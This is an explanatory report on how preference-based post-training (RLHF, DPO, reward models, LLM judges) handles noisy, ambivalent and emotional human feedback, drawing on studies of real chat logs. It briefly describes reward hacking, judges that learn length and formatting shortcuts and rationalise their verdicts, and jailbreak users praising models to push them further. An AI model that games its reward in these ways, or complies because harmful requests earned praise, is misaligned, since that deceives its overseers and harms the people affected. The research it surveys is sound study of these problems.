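# How mixed, noisy and emotional human feedback affects the training of language models

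## How language models learn from human judgements

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped. Developers use human judgements in this further training, which is called post-training.

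Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train language models on human judgements. Nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer or a suitable tone, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and they find that much easier than writing a good answer themselves. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. As of 2026, it is one of several post-training methods. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Human preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and tone.

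### The usual pipeline

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first fine-tune the raw model on example questions and answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT, according to Lambert) so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. They keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference model. The copy they continue to train is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

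The developers then sample two or more answers to the same prompt and show them to raters, people paid to judge answers, usually under written instructions. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The label is relative, so if both answers are wrong, the "chosen" one is only the less wrong of the two.

Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie, but training reduced each rating to a binary label. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. In most pipelines, a hesitant choice therefore produces the same training label as a confident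 one.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these human judgements, and train the policy against it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

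KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With β at 0.1, an answer ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.23 points of reward.

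Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty on moving away from the starting model. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far will produce answers that get high scores they don't deserve. Reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose, often arises this way. Second, the penalty stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

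### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

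To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all preference pairs. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B. A label that favours A gives a loss of 0.31 and a label that favours B gives a loss of 1.31, so a contradicting label changes the scores much more than an agreeing one. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 60 prefer A, the 60 labels raise the gap between the scores and the other 40 lower it. These effects balance when σ of the gap equals 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

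The score would be the same 0.405 whether six people in ten always preferred A and the other four always preferred B, or each person picked A six times in ten.

The formula itself has other limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another answer's score. The same text treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values really are single numbers. Giving each answer a single score also forces preferences into a consistent order. For example, no three scores can represent a group that prefers the brief answer to the thorough one, the thorough one to the friendly one, and the friendly one to the brief one. *Structure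 from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to replace scores with a game between policies.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs and skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, reward minus the charge for drift, and used the fact that its best possible policy has a known form:

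π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The best policy takes the reference probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. Z(x) is a normalising sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

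Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can report, and the loss for one preference pair becomes

−log σ( β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, scaled by β, plays the part of the score gap in Bradley–Terry. The outer −log σ is the same penalty that a reward model would pay for predicting the label badly.

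At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied gap is only 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.626. To reach a gap of 1, the two logarithms must differ by 10 when β is 0.1, but by only 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore fits the labels with smaller changes in probability, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

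DPO also weights examples during training. Each update is meant to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger the more wrongly the policy currently orders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. However, when a pair is mislabelled and the policy already orders it correctly, the weighting produces one of the largest steps. Because the loss depends only on a difference between the two answers, it can also fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO whose practical effect is still unclear.

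### Scalar reward models, generative reward models and LLM judges

The reward models described so far are scalar reward models, which output a single number for each answer. Developers usually build one from a fine-tuned language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. Such a model is fast and stable to train, but its scores come without explanations.

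An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores answers by following a prompt, without special training. Under a widely copied prompt from the 2023 benchmark MT-Bench, the judge must compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. It must ignore their length and the order in which they appear, give a short explanation, and finish with A, B or a tie.

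LLM judges now do much of the labelling that human raters used to do, and the obvious reason is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His book's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic labels are low-noise and high-bias. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement. Calling human labels "low-bias" is also generous, because the same book lists flattery, wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that models pick up from preference data.

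A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out an assessment and then a verdict or score. Papers use the term loosely. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, also counts prompted general-purpose models as generative reward models and treats the fine-tuned ones as a separate family. The distinction matters here because a trained generative reward model has learned from a particular set of preference labels, including any errors in them.

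If training requires a numerical score, it can be computed from the model's verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the common method, which is to use the log-probability the model assigns to the token for "A" or "B" after writing its explanation.

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), methods for producing these models have moved from prompting to imitation of good written judgements and DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning. In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model reads a question with two answers, gives a quick verdict, writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. The reward is +1 if the final verdict matches the preference label and −1 if it does not. The algorithm samples several such judgements for each pair and makes those with higher rewards more likely. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge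 of short stories with the same kind of all-or-nothing reward.

That reward doesn't depend on the quality of the assessment, so a careful comparison and a silly one score the same if both end in the right letter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, warn that a model trained this way learns to predict labels from length and formatting and then writes plausible criteria to justify the choice. Their model lists the differences between two answers, derives criteria from them and applies those criteria before giving a verdict. It is rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the reward is larger when its stated differences and criteria more closely match a list of reference evidence. But each pair still has a single correct verdict, so a label that won by six votes to four counts as much as a unanimous one.

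Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on standard tests, but Zhu and colleagues have since reported one that scored higher. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9% accuracy over three benchmarks, against 79.7% for the best scalar model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Without its written reflection, the same model's accuracy dropped to 76.8%, so the writing seems to account for about six points. Written assessments take computing time, since some rival judges produce around a thousand tokens per comparison. They also require a suitable starting model. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used human-annotated data to train reward models of both kinds, but had no success with an ordinary Llama model as the basis for the generative one and had to switch to a model already trained to reason before answering.

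### Rubrics and free-form reactions

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) define it formally as a set of weighted criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. In their setup, an LLM judge reads the whole list and returns one score between 0 and 1, which is the reward. A rubric can mix strict rules with looser principles. In one that Lambert reproduces, for a request about museum exhibits, the answer must include exactly five artifacts and use language that stimulates curiosity.

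Written criteria reduce the room for judgement but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model on medical questions five times, using identical rubrics but a different LLM judge each time. The model scored 0.257 on a health benchmark before this training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after it. Changing the judge alone therefore shifted the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the lowest-scoring run gained from training (0.039).

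Free-form feedback is any reaction given without a rubric. For example, a user might ask a model for a short status email to a manager about a late project, get five paragraphs, and reply, "ugh, way too long, but thanks I guess".

A rater who judges the same email under a rubric might fill in a sheet like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays under 100 words | 3 | No |
| States where the project stands | 3 | Yes |
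| Names the next step and its date | 2 | Yes |
| Has a suitable tone for a manager | 1 | Yes |

The email scores 6 out of 9 points, or 0.67. If the rater also sees a four-sentence version that meets every criterion, the record also includes a preference pair with the short version as the chosen answer. A second rater can check each line of the sheet. But the score depends on somebody's earlier decision to give brevity three times as much weight as tone, and the rater doesn't know whether the user would have sent the email anyway.

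It is unclear from the reply alone whether the feedback is positive or negative. The complaint is negative, but "thanks I guess" could be real gratitude, sarcasm or habit. A system that must label the message either thumbs up or thumbs down cannot record that uncertainty.

This feedback has a clearer target because the user mentions length, but the user doesn't mention the content. The facts and tone may have been fine, or the user may have stopped reading after the second paragraph. A negative label on the whole answer would teach the policy to avoid the parts that worked as well as the padding.

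The strength of the user's preference is even harder to infer. "Ugh" and "way" sound strong, but some people write like that about everything, and one message doesn't show whether this user does. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score between this email and a shorter one might be 0.4 or 3. The user never saw a shorter email, so there is no preference pair, and neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor DPO can use the message as it stands. Lambert notes that some methods can use a judgement of a single answer, but researchers have explored them less.

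The reply also doesn't show whether other users would agree with the judgement. This user had asked for something short, so the complaint may be that the model didn't follow the instruction, which nearly everyone would object to. Or the user may personally dislike long emails, or have had only two minutes before a meeting. An employee with a different manager might have wanted all five paragraphs.

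The reply does contain the reaction of the person who needed the email, which the rubric cannot supply. Many answers draw no comment, so developers may turn to implicit feedback, which is behaviour they read as a judgement though the user did not give it as one. If the user had copied the second paragraph and closed the window without replying, the log would show a copy event. A user who was delighted with that paragraph could have produced the same event as one who was cutting the email down by hand.

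## What users' feedback looks like in real conversations

The reply about the status email is invented, but researchers can study real ones in two large public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who used OpenAI's GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare models. Liu, Zhang and Choi note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat is closer to everyday use.

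### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into one positive category and four negative ones, and later studies adopted this scheme. It covers only what a user writes about the model's previous answer. The examples below are possible replies to the status email. The last column shows how many cases one of the researchers found by hand in LMSYS conversations.

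| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Thanks the model or approves of the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Write my manager a short email saying the project is late" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | Says what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, the new deadline is Friday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without a correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
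| Asking for clarification | Asks for detail or confirmation that the answer should have given | "Are you sure he needs to know this?" | 24 |

These 101 cases came from 77 of the 223 conversations that remained after the researchers removed non-English and offensive ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count requests for clarification among the four negative categories but place them somewhere between praise and complaint, because a user who wants more detail has usually seen something worth pursuing. Rephrasing is hard to spot without the earlier messages, since a repeated request looks just like a new one. The researchers left out a pattern from earlier work, in which the user ignores a mistake and carries on, because an annotator (a person who labels the messages afterwards) would have to know that the answer contained a mistake.

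The reply "ugh, way too long, but thanks I guess" fits three of the five categories. "Way too long" tells the model what is wrong, so the reply counts as pointing out an error with a correction. Because the user had already asked for a short email, an annotator could also read it as a repeat of the request. "Thanks" is the standard marker of positive feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi, who use the same scheme, allow one label per message and give corrections priority over the other negative categories. They would therefore label the reply a correction, which leaves out the irritation and the half-hearted thanks.

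### How often users react

To see how feedback develops over a conversation, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled the user messages after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about 54 of the conversations using the same guidelines, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither. It was 0.60 on the full set of categories, so the two often disagreed about what kind of feedback a message contained.

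Their counts of messages with feedback, by position in the conversation, are as follows:

| Collection | 2nd message | 3rd | 4th | 5th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 43 of 74 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 17 | 24 of 25 |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 | 85 of 86 |

In LMSYS, the share of user messages that contain feedback rises from 58% of second messages to 96% from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the share starts high and rises less. Most of this feedback is negative. The share may rise because satisfied users leave early, so the conversations that continue are those where something still needs fixing.

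There are two reasons not to rely much on the exact percentages. The LMSYS rates are high because these were conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The figures from Liu, Zhang and Choi also conflict with each other. Their table implies that 83% of the messages contained feedback. But when they tested an automatic detector on the same set, its labels were right 30% of the time for negative feedback, 26% for positive and 80% for none. They report an average of 67%, weighted by how common each class was, which is possible only if about a quarter of the messages contained feedback.

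*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate. The researchers had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat by the user's attitude to the previous answer. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Their definition was stricter than the five-category scheme because it required strong, explicit evidence of an attitude. Follow-up questions without that evidence counted as neutral, whereas the five-category scheme would count some of them as requests for clarification. The researchers had also removed queries of fewer than five words, which may have excluded some short thanks and complaints. They then read 200 of the messages themselves and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, while the other 14% were related questions that might hint at an opinion.

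Praise is rare by either definition. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. A user who doesn't say thank you is therefore only weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

Simulated users don't reproduce this pattern well. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations from the same two collections with conversations in which language models played the user on the same tasks. The simulated users gave much more praise and tended to write more. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told simply to act as a human user. A model trained on WildChat messages came closer to the real mix of feedback but wrote only 90 words.

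Users of coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, complain far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Yet across the whole collection, an LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Many of these complaints seem to be a normal part of guiding an agent through work that ends well. Counting each one as a failed answer during training would misrepresent much of how people work with agents.

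### What a reader of the log can miss

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so researchers prompt language models to do it. Liu, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the definitions and several worked examples. On full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. It found 69% of the messages with feedback when the researchers shortened each conversation to a brief excerpt around the feedback.

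A stronger model might match the annotators better, but the annotators are also guessing at what the user thought. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested detection against users' own reports. It used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The task was to pick out those messages. Random guessing would score 17.8 and a perfect ranking would score 100. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 from the user's message alone. A much smaller model trained on some of the data scored 33.1, which is still weak.

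Some messages show why it is hard to judge whether a user is satisfied. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied to the result with only "SHORTER". Another, who was collecting unusual uses for a brick, asked for "10 more" and then "5 more". Both were dissatisfied, but an outsider could easily have thought the brick user was enjoying the list, and "SHORTER" could have come from someone who liked the bio and wanted a second version.

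GPT-5.1's score fell to 19.9, barely above chance, when it was also given the answer that the user was reacting to. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified changes of topic as dissatisfaction. In one case, a satisfied user had replied to an explanation of a search function with a line of code. The dataset is small. It also contains near-identical messages that one user marked as dissatisfied and another did not, which probably limits any method that uses only the text.

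### When praise and complaints mislead

Even when a user's attitude is read correctly, it can be a poor guide to the quality of the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi ran 6,000 user messages through a toxicity classifier and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, in both collections. When they read the messages, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were jailbreak attempts, in which users try to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. These users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests.

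Praise can still be informative, but it tends to mean something different on a site where people test models, such as LMSYS, than on one where they use them, such as WildChat. On a score of prompt quality that covers features such as specificity and complexity, LMSYS prompts that led to praise averaged 0.181, against 0.311 for random ones. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, at 0.331 against 0.314. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildChat users were often praising good answers to demanding requests.

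An angry reply to a refusal doesn't show whether the model was wrong to refuse. A user who asked for something dangerous can write the same complaint as a user whose harmless question was refused, and only the original request shows which complaint is justified. Peng and colleagues used a language model to check for complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 of them while building a dataset of 186,000 labelled answers. Such cases are rare partly because refusals are rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi found refusals in fewer than 3% of answers, and no more often before complaints than elsewhere. But these errors all push the model towards answering requests it should refuse, so collecting more feedback would not cancel them out.

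Some users praise and complain in one message. One wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". Liu, Zhang and Choi read "Good answer" as positive and the request to continue as negative, because the answer had stopped too soon. Only five of their 443 messages fitted more than one category, so such cases may matter little for overall counts. They matter more to a developer who wants to know what to change, because one label for the whole answer doesn't show which part was good and which was bad.

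A label that records only polarity (positive or negative) has this weakness even when the message is simple. "Could you label the y-axis in this plot?" and "That's incorrect" would both count as negative, although the plot may need only a small addition and the other answer may need replacing. A thumbs-down or an angry emoji conveys only polarity, but a written complaint often contains more detail, which some schemes try to keep. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts follow-ups into new requests, new attempts at the same task with feedback, new attempts without feedback, and positive feedback. This separates a bare "try again" from one with instructions on what to try. The status-email reply fits these categories poorly too, because the user may have taken the long version and left without wanting another attempt.

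Knowing that feedback is negative also doesn't show whether it applies to other users. A later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is useful to that user, but a model that learned from it to give everyone vegan recipes would be worse. The study used a language model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and 47.9% was classified as applying to everyone. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%. By this estimate, about half of the complaints in real conversations either ask for a personal adjustment or contain nothing that would improve the answer for others.

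### Why users don't say more

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding or research, and five had little experience of doing so. The researchers identified four barriers to useful feedback, and both the model and the user contribute to each.

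The barrier of common ground arises when the model loses track of the goal in a long conversation and the user starts a new chat instead of explaining the goal again. The barrier of verifiability arises when the model invents facts or sources. Checking takes effort, so users under time pressure skim the answer or paste it unread, and they don't complain about errors they never notice. The barrier of communication exists partly because models seldom ask what an unclear request means and users can find it hard to explain what is wrong. One user said, "Sometimes I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". In the barrier of informativeness, the model does too little or makes changes that nobody asked for, and the user replies with something as uninformative as "try again".

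Many participants gave up on feedback and instead restarted the chat, switched to another model or fixed the text by hand. Some inexperienced users hadn't known that they could tell the model what was wrong. Restarts, switches and manual fixes leave little or no trace in a log, so the most dissatisfied users may have written nothing that a researcher could label.

The same team then tested whether a better interface would help. Their system, FeedbackGPT, looked like ChatGPT but let users comment on highlighted passages, compare versions side by side and open a panel in which the model asked questions about vague feedback. Twenty people each completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message in which a participant tried to correct or guide the model.

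| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The gain in clarity could be due to chance, but the other three gains were statistically significant. Participants still wrote comments like "Need one more version". Some of the extra length may come from the interface, which attached the highlighted passage to each comment before sending it to the model.

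Better feedback barely changed how people rated the results. On a five-point scale, they rated their productivity 3.65 with FeedbackGPT and 3.63 with ChatGPT, and the quality of the finished text 3.91 and 3.87, respectively. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also described FeedbackGPT's interface as more mentally demanding, and nine felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

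## Error, disagreement and missing opinions

Developers often call any label that contradicts the majority "noise". Such a label can come from a mistake, a sincere difference in taste or a guess by someone with no opinion, and the majority itself can be wrong.

### One split with four causes

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the same prompt, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Any of the following could produce that result.

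| Cause | What the people want | Same choice if asked again | Suitable training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | All 100 prefer A, but each picks the wrong answer 40% of the time | 52% | A, by a wide margin |
| Disagreement | 60 firmly want A and 40 firmly want B | 100% | A for some users, B for others |
| Missing opinions | 20 prefer A, and 80 have no view and guess | 60% | A, but with little weight |
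| Flattery | All 100 would prefer B on reflection, but a compliment in A sways 60 of them | 100% | B |

The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap of 0.405 in all four cases. If the minority labels are mistakes, the gap is too small, because everyone wants A. If people disagree, the gap accurately describes the disagreement, but a policy trained to maximise the reward will tend to give everyone A, including the 40 people who want B. If most people have no opinion, A is a reasonable choice, though 80 people would have been just as happy with B. If flattery produced the preference for A, the gap has the wrong sign, and collecting ten thousand more labels in the same way would not correct it.

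### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people again can help show why they split 60–40. If each person slips 40% of the time, 36% will be right both times (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% will be wrong both times (0.4 × 0.4), so 52% will repeat their choice. If 20 out of 100 people have a view and the other 80 guess, the 20 and about half of the guessers will repeat their choice, or about 60% of the group. People with firm preferences always repeat their choice, and so do people who fall for the same compliment every time.

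A second round therefore separates slips from disagreement. Separating slips from missing opinions is harder, because with 100 people the difference between 52% and 60% could easily be chance. After five rounds, about 9% of people who slip would have made the same choice every time, compared with 25% of a crowd of mostly guessers. These figures assume that each slip is independent. Someone who remembers their first choice, or skims the same paragraph again, will look more consistent than they are.

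Repeating the comparison, however many times, cannot distinguish disagreement from the effect of flattery. To do that, researchers would have to change the answer, for example by cutting the compliment from A and checking whether the 60 people still prefer it.

Preference datasets rarely include repeated questions, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a small set. People compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this rate would be expected if everyone had a stable preference but chose the other answer by mistake 20% of the time, or if people had a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and guessed in the rest.

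The participants may have had some idea of how firm their choices were. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better", although the sample is too small to rule out chance. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

### The argument that some preferences don't exist

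Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels contain preferences before deciding how to combine them. They identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each rater has a preference about the answers, the task records it correctly, and combining many raters' labels recovers a true signal when raters disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third, because disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, though they accept that all three are reasonable when one answer is clearly better.

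Their next premise is that people often answer questions without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. People also form constructed preferences, which they put together on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". Two raters may also understand the same criterion differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to the other.

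Most of this evidence comes from surveys and laboratory choices, so the argument holds only if rating a chatbot's answers is a similar task. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a survey. They think the tasks are most similar when raters judge qualities such as political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. Some direct evidence comes from an RLHF experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Raters did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences, which suggests that they were not strongly attached to those preferences.

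The last premise is that a genuine preference should stay the same despite irrelevant changes in how or when someone asks about it. Inconsistent answers are then evidence that the preference is weak, badly measured or missing. But consistent answers don't prove that the ratings measure what the developers intended, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repetition test.

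Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a richer statistical model of label noise to absorb the inconsistency, because its causes need different remedies. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix tasks that confuse raters, and use genuine preferences for training. That seems right for the four causes above, since no noise level would lead the model to infer a preference for B in the flattery case.

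They propose four checks. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers shows whether raters are taking shortcuts, and comparing a rater's judgements on related items shows whether they have a coherent position. Repeating items is the simplest check, and in their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

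### Evidence from two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to an answer that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

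These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contained only inconsistent cases. The researchers also classified the cases partly by topic. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic messages as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about such exchanges. But the person who scored the greeting may have been content with it every time and not known what score to give it. The same person might have chosen consistently between a polite greeting and a rude one.

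In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

Two of the pairs illustrate the difference between random error and directional bias, which is error in the same direction across people. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters would not remove the gap between these averages. The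 gap may not be an error, though, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably think one of the reactor requests was worse.

### What filtering removes

Removing raters whose labels seem to contain no preference can change the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and treated raters as less consistent the more their scores varied within a theme, compared with random sets of their own scores. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

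The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. In its simulations, five raters at a time judged each prompt. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters would change the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

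The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because varied scores within a theme need not contradict each other. A rater might give 10 to a question about self-harm statistics and 95 to a request for methods. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the rater look less consistent than someone who gives 90 to everything about self-harm. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic over those who judge by detail, and the former may well call more prompts harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

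The main objection to filtering is that it may exclude people who sincerely disagree. Li and colleagues interpret the same PluriHarms scores as evidence of real differences between people. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with interactions between traits included. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, much of the disagreement between raters could come from values that the questionnaires missed, or from slips and guesses.

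Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for the objection in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified spammers, people who answer without real effort. One contains safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other contains survey answers from 207 people, 40 of them spammers. The researchers tested three common methods that rate each person's reliability from their labels alone, and removed the lowest-rated people first. The methods often removed sincere dissenters. Once more than about 5% of people had been removed, every method moved the average label further from the non-spammers' average.

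The methods failed partly because they are based on a mistaken idea of how spammers label. Most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random.

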